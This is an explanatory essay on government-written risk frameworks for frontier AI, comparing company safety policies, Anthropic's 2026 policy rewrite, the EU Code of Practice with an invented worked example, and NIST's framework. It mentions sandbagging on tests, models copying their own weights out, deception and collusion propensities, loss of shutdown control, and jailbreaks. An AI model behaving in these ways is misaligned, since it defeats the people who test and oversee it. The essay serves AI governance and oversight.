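# Government-Written Risk Management Frameworks for Frontier AI

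## Company safety policies and the case for a government version

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since September 2023, the companies that build these models have been publishing documents that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has one. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. With these company safety policies, the developer writes the text, runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

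A government framework is the same kind of document, but a public body sets, commissions or approves its content. The European Union already has one in operation, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The United States has voluntary federal guidance, state laws and competing bills in Congress. Much of the argument over whether governments should write these frameworks depends on how the company versions work and what happened to the best-known one in early 2026.

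### The parts of a company policy

The central part of a company's safety policy is a promise to apply a stricter set of safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. Anthropic (2026) calls this an if-then commitment in the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy.

Anthropic's commitment on weapons, as it stood in 2025, shows how the parts work together. The company began with a threat model, which is a plausible route from an AI model to a catastrophe. In this one, a person with modest training uses a chatbot to learn how to make weapons. Anthropic then derived a capability threshold from the threat model: the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

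Anthropic then evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by running trials of how much access to the model helped novices, checking how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scoring it on a public biology benchmark. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must put in place the safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These include classifiers, which are filters that screen both the user's questions and the model's answers, and tighter protection of the model weights. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and a thief could run them on other machines. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back. A named employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, oversees the process.

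Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. All three companies acted because they could not show that a model was safe, without first having to show that it was dangerous.

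METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) makes a wider comparison, sorting the contents of twelve policies into nine elements. METR is a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Policies with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities that call for new safeguards | 9 |
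| Model weight security | To protect the weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | To restrict access to dangerous abilities, or train the model to refuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | To hold back a release if safeguards lag | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | To stop building the model if safeguards lag | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test hard enough that the model's real ability shows | 7 |
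| Evaluation timing | To test at stated points or intervals | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the policy periodically | 12 |

Every company in the table commits to some oversight and to some revision of its policy. Fewer commit to halting, and the fewest commit to fully eliciting a model's capabilities in testing. The other commitments depend on full elicitation, because a carelessly tested model will look safe. The table slightly overstates current commitments, since METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced with a version that commits it to less on halting.

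The policies spread largely through a diplomatic event, the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, agreeing to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. According to Bengio and colleagues, the number of companies with such a policy more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR counted twelve by December 2025, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing that METR recognised as such a policy.

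### Who writes the text

Three arrangements are easy to run together, because all of them end with a document on a company's website.

Under a voluntary company policy, the developer sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and may rewrite the policy. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a small example. In February 2026, the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people for such discoveries. In October, Anthropic marked the goal as completed based on its own comparison of the two, and it may well be right.

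Some company safety policies are required by law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess capability thresholds, but each company still chooses where to set its thresholds.

Under a government framework, a public text governs what a company's safety policy contains. Developers that sign the EU Code must define measurable tiers, based on model capabilities, for each serious risk they identify, and at least one tier must lie above what the model can currently do. Developers still fill in the tiers themselves, so the Code falls between a rule that only requires companies to have a policy and one in which officials choose the numbers.

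A company that must comply with whatever safety policy it writes has a reason to commit to less. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a charge by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. This is a critic's reading, but the incentive is real, and a law that lets the company decide the content does not remove it.

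The two institutions most often suggested to write a government framework are the European Commission's AI Office and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and organised the drafting of the Code. NIST, an agency of the Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and voluntary guidance, and cannot fine AI developers. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, works with developers on testing frontier models.

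### Reasons for a public author

Anthropic now decides how much risk is acceptable through Risk Reports, public assessments that it issues every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each report to explain whether the benefits of the company's models justify their risks, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The people whom an engineered pandemic would kill have no part in that decision, and most of them are not customers who could switch to another company.

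*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued early on that self-regulation was a useful first step, but that creating the standards would take wider public discussion and government intervention. The white paper's contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Elected officials might well choose a level of risk that no company would. For example, Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". This argument supports having a public body choose the tolerable level of risk, but it does not address who should design the biology tests.

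A more mundane reason for a government version is consistency between firms. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological risk if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers whether a model adds to the expected harm from actors with low to medium resources, against a baseline without generative AI. Microsoft's "High" level covers meaningful help to an expert with a novel weapon, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one. According to METR's summary, Cohere's policy does not list biological weapons and concentrates on matters such as malware and discriminatory outputs. Two of these companies could test the same model, get identical results and reach different conclusions about safeguards. Some variety is useful while nobody knows which threshold is right, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether one company's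 "High" is stricter than another's.

Competition also discourages developers from holding back a model until its safeguards are ready. A developer that waits alone loses sales and its lead, while everyone shares the benefit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute.

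### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until then Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This was never an unconditional promise to pause, though many readers took it as one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces an escape clause through the earlier versions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the clause to say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

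Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 protections regardless. It had earlier committed to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights of more capable models, but it now only recommends that level of security to the industry.

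Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case that worries most people. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this is more a statement of attitude than a commitment.

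Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The announcement describes three further pressures:

- The thresholds turned out to be vague in practice. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, yet those tests do not establish that it is high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it ended.
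- Federal politics in the United States had moved towards competitiveness and growth.
- The highest safeguards may be out of reach for one company. The research institute RAND judged its top level of weight security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

Williams and Freund report a fourth consideration, that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would bring heavy burdens or even a pause.

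The collective action problem is a strong argument for common rules that bind every developer. Anthropic writes in its own policy that the best route is probably for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. Legally requiring each firm to follow its own policy would not be enough, because firms would still be under pressure to match the competitor with the weakest policy. But under a government framework, the AI Office or NIST would face the same vague thresholds and inconclusive tests. A national framework would also leave competition between countries in place, which is why Anthropic wants governments to harmonise their standards of evidence.

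In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's lobbying for regulation fell short of what the company's own reasoning implied. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for much more. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he argued voluntary commitments are insufficient because one company's failure can put the public at risk, and that regulators should be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, in an industry where the leading American companies are often a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can still slow down without a law requiring it, but Anthropic chose the timing and length, and no competitor had to do the same.

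### Objections

Developers know more than officials do because they have the models, the specialists and the unpublished test results. Even they find the work hard. Anthropic redefined its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". An agency working alone would probably do worse. Anderljung and colleagues proposed writing the standards through a process that includes many stakeholders, which brings in the developers' knowledge and also gives the regulated firms influence over the text.

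Public bodies are also slow to revise their rules. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026, according to its log (Anthropic, 2026) and the July edition. The first version called for evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between the models tested and the danger threshold. Thirteen months later Anthropic dropped both, because the schedule rushed the testing and the science could not support the number. A regulator that had copied those details into a rule in 2023 might have been stuck with them for years. But easy revision also let Anthropic remove its pause pledge with its own board's approval. A commitment that is slow to change is worth more to the people relying on it, so it makes sense to keep test methods easy to update and basic obligations hard to change.

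Political control is a further worry, because an agency answers to a government that has other aims, and a new administration can tell it to loosen the text. Companies can also shape the rules before they are adopted. thezvi doubted that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

Last, a legal minimum can become a maximum. Once a public text defines what is adequate, a firm that does more pays extra and gets no legal credit. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his November proposals as a floor and opposes broad preemption of state law. That would leave states free to demand more, but it would not give companies a reason to exceed what the law requires. The evidence so far is thin and comes from one firm, Anthropic. It still publishes a voluntary roadmap that it says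 is much more detailed than existing legislation requires, alongside the compliance document that its critics consider weaker.

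## How the EU Code of Practice works, step by step

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its legal category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers of these models a method for carrying out their duties. Signing is voluntary, as the European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The document's chapters on transparency and copyright cover every general-purpose model. Its chapter on safety and security deals with dangerous capabilities, and "the Code" below means that chapter.

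The independent experts who drafted the text assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. They say so in a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The official version, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, is 40 pages long and contains ten commitments, a glossary and four appendices.

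Most of a developer's work under the Code goes into two documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages risk across all its models, and corresponds to a company safety policy. The Model Report covers one model and explains why the developer considers its risks acceptable.

### Writing the Framework

A company starts with the Framework, which must contain:

- the points during development at which the company will run extra, quicker tests, and why it chose them
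- the criteria it will use to decide whether a risk is acceptable, including its risk tiers
- an outline of the safeguards that it would need at each tier
- an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier that its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead, and by what process
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
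- how it will update the document

A risk tier is a defined level of a particular risk, and does the job of a capability threshold in a company policy.

The company must "confirm" the Framework, which means completing its own internal approvals, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk category and at least two weeks before releasing the model in the EU. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, and the same limit applies to every later update. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to use the Framework.

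METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and based it mainly on the Code. The November 2025 edition also covers California's Senate Bill 53, with a key marking the source of each passage. Much of the text is ready to copy, and elsewhere there are notes in square brackets on what the developer should add. The section on timelines, for instance, has blanks for the chance of passing the highest tier reached so far within a given number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the assumptions behind them.

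METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code and says it does not consider the template state of the art. The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's account, a company that only filled in the blanks would not meet that requirement.

### Assessing a model throughout its life

Testing starts well before release. At each trigger point set in its Framework, the company runs light evaluations, which can be automated and do not have to meet the standards for a full assessment. METR suggests running them at each doubling of effective compute, a measure of training effort that includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. METR's template adds trigger points after each phase of post-training, before new teams get access to the model, and before the model is given new tools or is used for significant work inside the company.

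In a full assessment, the company identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete the assessment before releasing the model, and repeat it whenever it has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. It must normally repeat the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market.

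The company must also review the Framework itself at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if something goes seriously wrong. The review considers whether the procedures suit the models the company expects to have over the next year, and whether the company has followed its own rules. The company must list any breaches and the reasons for them. Every new version of the Framework must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. A signatory could still drop a promise from its Framework, as Anthropic dropped its pause pledge from its voluntary policy, but it would have to give the AI Office its reasons within five business days of confirming the new version.

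### Identifying the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such weapons easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure.
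- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must then list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, concentration of power, and risks to privacy and animal welfare. To guide the search, an appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other sources of risk. Propensities are tendencies in a model's behaviour, such as deceiving people or colluding with other AI systems.

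A risk stays on the list only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The first condition could exclude many risks. For example, a developer might argue that discriminatory output is just as common in weaker models and so falls outside the definition, even though the Code names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk.

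For each risk that remains, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In one of METR's examples, a malicious person with basic knowledge of biology uses the model's step-by-step help on genetic modification, equipment and cultivation to develop a dangerous pathogen.

### Analysing them

The company now has to work out how likely and how severe each risk is. It gathers background information from sources such as research papers, incident databases and expert interviews. It also tests the model and traces the steps by which the model could lead to harm. It keeps collecting evidence after release, partly by giving independent researchers free access to the model.

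The Code's testing standards are among its most detailed. Evaluators must try at least as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as people misusing the model might. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. They need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because when a model refuses to answer a question about viruses, evaluators learn little about its abilities.

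Under the appendix on evaluations, a suitable evaluator might have a relevant PhD, have developed a widely used evaluation method, or have three years of experience in the field. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators unless an exemption applies.

The resulting estimate can be rough. A company can give a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, but the Code also allows a single word such as "moderate". Two companies could therefore both comply while giving the AI Office estimates that nobody can compare.

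### Deciding whether to go ahead

The company compares its findings with the risk tiers in its Framework. Each of the four mandatory risks must have measurable tiers, including one the model has not reached. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain why using its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing, later gains in capability and safeguard failures.

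The European Commission's text does not specify where any tier should lie. METR had to invent the ones in its November 2025 template:

| Risk | What the model could do | How METR would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence, tier 1 | Carry out damaging attacks by itself, at no more than the cost of human experts | Solves, with 50% reliability, challenges that take a median expert 8 hours |
| Cyber offence, tier 2 | Run sophisticated attacks lasting several days | The same, for challenges that take 40 hours |
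| Chemical and biological weapons | Greatly improve a non-expert's chance of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people | Benchmark scores similar to those of three models whose developers had already taken precautions |
| Loss of control, through AI research | Set off a cycle of faster and faster AI progress | Completes, with 50% reliability, machine learning projects that take experts 40 hours or more, or more than doubles the pace of researchers' work |
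| Loss of control, through sabotage | Undermine the developer's own security or safety research | Any of several signs, such as 80% reliability on software tasks longer than 8 hours |
| Harmful manipulation | Left blank | Left blank |

METR states that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that the matching safeguards may be too weak. The template shows how much freedom a developer has, because two versions with different thresholds both have the form the Code requires. In the August edition, the AI research tier began at 8-hour projects. By November, METR had raised that threshold to 40 hours and required a higher level of security at that tier.

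METR's template leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of its weapons tier, because METR expects radiological weapons to cause relatively few deaths and nuclear materials are so hard to obtain. Those are reasonable arguments, but the Code's mandatory category includes both. It is more worrying that the template leaves the tier for harmful manipulation blank, because every signatory needs a measurable tier for that risk and METR specialises in evaluating models.

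After making this comparison, the company may develop, release or use the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before it proceeds, for instance by adding safeguards, restricting access or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on the market. The company must also act if it can foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable. These requirements cover use within the company as well as public release.

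### Safeguards

The Code requires safety measures that are appropriate and hold up against people who try to break them, but it lets developers choose which measures to use. One way people try to break them is jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. The Code's examples of safety measures include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, screening questions and answers, and limiting early access to vetted users.

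The Code's security rules require a company to state which attackers it intends to keep out. At a minimum, it must plan for a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. This group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The company must also protect against insiders, which under the Code include an AI model that tries to copy its own weights out of the company.

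An appendix lists the security measures. The company must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, and check at least every six months who has access. Staff who might handle unreleased weights undergo background checks. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. These measures take time to put in place, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives them as an example of work that a new signatory can finish after it signs.

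The Code's minimum security requirement does not mention hackers working for a state, so each company must decide whether the "other expected threat actors" it has to consider include governments. Even Anthropic has given up its commitment to keep state hackers out, so other careful companies may well decide that governments are not included, which is cheaper. The security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

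### Reporting to the AI Office

In the Model Report, the company explains why it decided to go ahead. It describes the model and how it was made, the risks, the test results, and the safeguards and their limitations. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It might write that the justification would fail if someone found a jailbreak that works for every dangerous question. These conditions give the AI Office something specific to check later.

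The report includes material that companies often keep private. For each relevant evaluation, the company provides at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company also compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

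A company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. It can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, but it must then provide a shorter interim report without delay. The interim report gives the reasons for going ahead with the release and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. Officials may therefore see the detailed test results up to three weeks after the public starts using the model. Even without an extension, the Code does not give them time to read the report before release.

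If the case for a model's safety weakens, the company must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time". If the company plans a change that would weaken the case, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due in less than a month.

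### Responsibilities, incidents and records

Companies must divide responsibility for risk among people with different interests. The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. Executives such as the head of research or the head of product manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and has no responsibility for research or products. A board committee oversees the process, and someone like a head of internal audit reports to the board on whether the process works. All of them need enough staff, money, information and computing power. Smaller companies can use a simpler structure.

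The Code also calls for a healthy risk culture, which is hard to verify. The signs it suggests include anonymous surveys showing that staff feel able to raise concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report reasonable concerns about systemic risk to the authorities.

When a model contributes to serious harm, the deadline for the first report to the AI Office depends on the type of harm:

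| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved in an incident. A company could gain time by investigating slowly, so the Code also requires it to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, the news and social media. The company must send further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

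The company keeps its incident records for at least five years and detailed technical documentation, including its evaluations and safeguards, for at least ten years after the model's release. It has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove commercially sensitive information.

### The exemption for similarly safe models

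A full assessment would be excessive for a small model that does nothing new. The Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing model, which the Code calls the safe reference model.

The company must show that the new model does not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The company must also not know of any other difference, such as a new design or weaker safeguards, that would make the new model materially riskier.

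The company makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify on biological weapons risk but still need the full process for cyber offence. For each risk where the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to use outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also no longer has to update the Model Report every six months. The company still has to identify the model's risks and submit a report that justifies the comparison.

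A reference model must normally have been through the full process. However, the Code also accepts models that were on the market before it was published on 10 July 2025, as long as the company knows enough about them and has no reason to think their risks are unacceptable. Nobody had assessed those models under the Code, which is probably a minor weakness for the most advanced new models, because they will score higher than anything from early 2025, but it matters more for smaller ones. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

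### An example: a new biological risk tier before release

Larkfield is an invented company that has signed the Code. It is training Larkfield 2, its first model in the systemic-risk category, and plans to release it on 1 March 2027. Its Framework includes the chemical and biological tier from METR's template, with the safeguards that METR attaches to it. Larkfield's earlier, weaker model never came close to that tier.

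On 1 February, after the last phase of training, Larkfield runs its light evaluations. The model scores about as well on biology benchmarks as Claude Opus 4, one of METR's three reference models. Under the tier's wording, Larkfield must presume that the model has reached it.

| Date | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2026 | Larkfield notifies the Commission that its model will fall in the systemic-risk category | A confirmed Framework by 7 December |
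| 7 December | Larkfield confirms its Framework | Unredacted access for the AI Office by 14 December |
| 1 February 2027 | Light evaluations put the model in the biological tier | A deeper assessment of the risk |
| 26 February | Internal and outside evaluators finish 20 business days of testing | A decision on whether the risk is acceptable |
| 1 March | Larkfield calls off the planned release | Safeguards and a new assessment before it proceeds |
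| 5 March | Larkfield confirms a new version of its Framework with a higher tier | Access for the AI Office by 12 March |
| 19 March | The new assessment finds the risk acceptable | Written reasons, including the safety margin |
| 22 March | Larkfield releases the model | A Model Report for the AI Office on the same day, or an interim one |
| 22 September | The model is still Larkfield's most capable | An updated Model Report, unless an exception applies |
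| 22 March 2028 | A year has passed since release | A review of the Framework by this date |

METR's template requires independent assurance about weight security before development of such a model begins. The standard is Level 3 on RAND's scale, which is meant to stop most malicious attackers. Larkfield had estimated a 50% chance of reaching the tier within a year, so it arranged the security review before training started. Without that estimate, it would have discovered in February that it had already broken its own Framework.

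The full tests confirm that, without safeguards, the model gives a non-expert substantial help. The head of research, who manages the risk, wants to keep the launch date. The chief risk officer reports to the board's risk committee that the safeguards for this tier are not ready, and Larkfield determines that the risk is unacceptable. It postpones the release. Because the rule also covers development and internal use, Larkfield lets only the staff testing and fixing the model continue to use it.

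Larkfield spends the next three weeks on the safeguards in its Framework. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, screens questions and answers, monitors use and checks the identity of anyone who wants advanced help with biology. The template also calls for thousands of hours of searching for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards generally. Fifty people working 40 hours a week can put in 6,000 hours in three weeks. They find none, and the second assessment allows Larkfield to proceed.

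Larkfield must also update its Framework. The Code requires at least one tier for this risk that the model has not reached, and the model has now reached the only one Larkfield had. Larkfield adds a tier for models that could bring experts up to the level of a leading state weapons programme, as METR suggests for a developer in this position. It also has to describe the safeguards for the new tier and estimate when its models will reach it. The Code does not make clear whether the two-week waiting period before release applies to a revised Framework or only to the original, so to be safe Larkfield confirms the new version 17 days before the launch.

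If someone finds a universal jailbreak in June, Larkfield must reconsider whether the model is still acceptable, update its Model Report, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. The Code sets no fixed deadline for this. If someone steals the model's weights, Larkfield must report the breach within five days of finding out.

If Larkfield had written only the higher tier into its Framework in December, the same test scores would have triggered no new tier. Larkfield would still have had to finish its assessment and explain to the AI Office why help for non-experts was an acceptable risk, but its own Framework would not have prevented a release on 1 March.

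### Compared with a company safety policy

The Code addresses most of the same topics as the company policies that METR compared in 2025, and turns many common practices into requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI against the Code's measures on safeguards, and the Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) does the same for release decisions and responsibilities. The figures below come from METR's comparison of twelve policies.

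| Part | Company safety policies | The Code | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Each company chooses | Four mandatory risks and a search for others | Which other risks count |
| Thresholds or tiers | In 9 of 12 | At least one tier not yet reached for each mandatory risk | Where each tier lies |
| Testing | 7 of 12 commit to full elicitation | Testers must match the efforts of likely attackers | Which tests to use and what scores matter |
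| Security of weights | In 11 of 12 | A minimum set of attackers and a list of measures | Whether to defend against states |
| Halting | Deployment in 9 of 12, development in 8 | No development, release or use while the risk is unacceptable | What is acceptable |
| Reporting | Each company chooses what to disclose | Unredacted Framework and detailed Model Report for the AI Office | Much of what the public sees |
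| Incidents | Not among METR's nine common elements | First report within 2 to 15 days | Whether its model was involved |
| Revision | In all 12 | A review at least once a year, and a changelog | What to change |

The Code's largest additions to company policies are deadlines and reporting to a public body. A company policy can promise careful testing, but outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of the results. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the company's Framework, its test results, samples of the model's answers, and its reasons for going ahead. The rule on halting is also broader than Anthropic's current promises to delay, and it makes no explicit exception for a company with a careless competitor close behind.

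Most of these duties still depend on tiers that the developer writes. The tiers determine which safeguards a model needs and, to a large extent, whether its risks are acceptable. There is a good reason to let developers set them, because workable thresholds are hard to define and can quickly go out of date. But a company with undemanding tiers can follow every step of the procedure and end up with weak safeguards.

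The main limit on that freedom is the requirement that a Framework be state of the art. The European Commission's glossary defines this as going beyond best practice, which it defines as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available. A company with much looser tiers than its competitors would find it hard to meet that standard. The definition offers less protection if the leading companies all loosen their tiers together, because the standard depends partly on the practices they accept.

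## What NIST has written and what a frontier version would add

The EU Code requires signatories to set risk tiers and act on them, but lets them choose where the tiers lie. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the main American text on AI risk, has no tiers. It is a voluntary guide for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Congress called for it in a 2020 law. NIST held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts, then published the framework in January 2023, eight months before the first company safety policy.

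### What the framework asks of an organisation

NIST divides risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that reads X-rays. Under Govern, it decides who is responsible for the software, trains those people and writes down its procedures. Under Map, it works out where staff will use the software, whom a mistake could hurt and how badly, and whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the software in conditions like those on its own wards and keeps monitoring it once it is in use. Under Manage, it ranks the risks, deals with the worst and prepares to switch the software off if it fails.

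The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each briefly describing something the organisation should have in place. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the online edition of this part, lets users choose among the subcategories and take the functions in almost any order. NIST adds that the actions are not a checklist.

How safe a system must be depends on the organisation's risk tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Under the framework, an organisation should follow any limit that a law or industry rule already sets, and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of its own.

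This works fairly well for the hospital. Regulators already set standards for medical devices, and the hospital knows its patients and will bear the consequences of many of its own mistakes. A frontier developer has much less to go on. Few outside rules define how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and most of the people at risk have no dealings with the company. A developer that follows subcategory Map 5.1 estimates the likelihood and size of each possible harm, but the framework contains no number to compare those estimates with.

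NIST left the number out because acceptable risk varies with the use and researchers had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk. The agency also conceded that, while people still disagree about tolerances, there may be settings where a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable", and frontier AI looks like one of them.

In the one passage of the framework that resembles a halting rule, NIST writes that if an AI system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage those risks. But NIST doesn't specify which capabilities would count as catastrophic or which findings about a model would require a halt, and it leaves the organisation to decide whether the passage applies.

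### Two subcategories rewritten

Map 1.5 is the closest the framework comes to a threshold. It reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Under Measure 2.6, the closest it comes to a matching test, the organisation regularly evaluates the system for safety risks and shows that it is safe, can fail safely, and has remaining risk that "does not exceed the risk tolerance".

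A developer could write down that it accepts a model that helps novices make biological weapons. If tests then showed that its model did so, the developer would have satisfied Map 1.5 and stayed within its tolerance under Measure 2.6. It would struggle to claim that the model was safe, but it would also be the one judging that claim.

Here are the same two subcategories turned into a threshold and a response. The numbers are invented.

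| Subcategory | NIST's version, in brief | A frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | The organisation sets and records its risk tolerance | A developer must treat a model as unacceptable if it at least doubles a novice's chance of producing a pathogen that could kill more than 100 people, compared with a novice who has the internet but no AI model |
| Measure 2.6 | The organisation tests regularly and shows that the remaining risk is within its tolerance | Before release, outside evaluators run a trial with the model's safeguards off. If the model reaches the threshold, or the trial cannot rule that out, the developer withholds it until a second trial, with safeguards on, rules it out. The developer reports each result to NIST within five business days |

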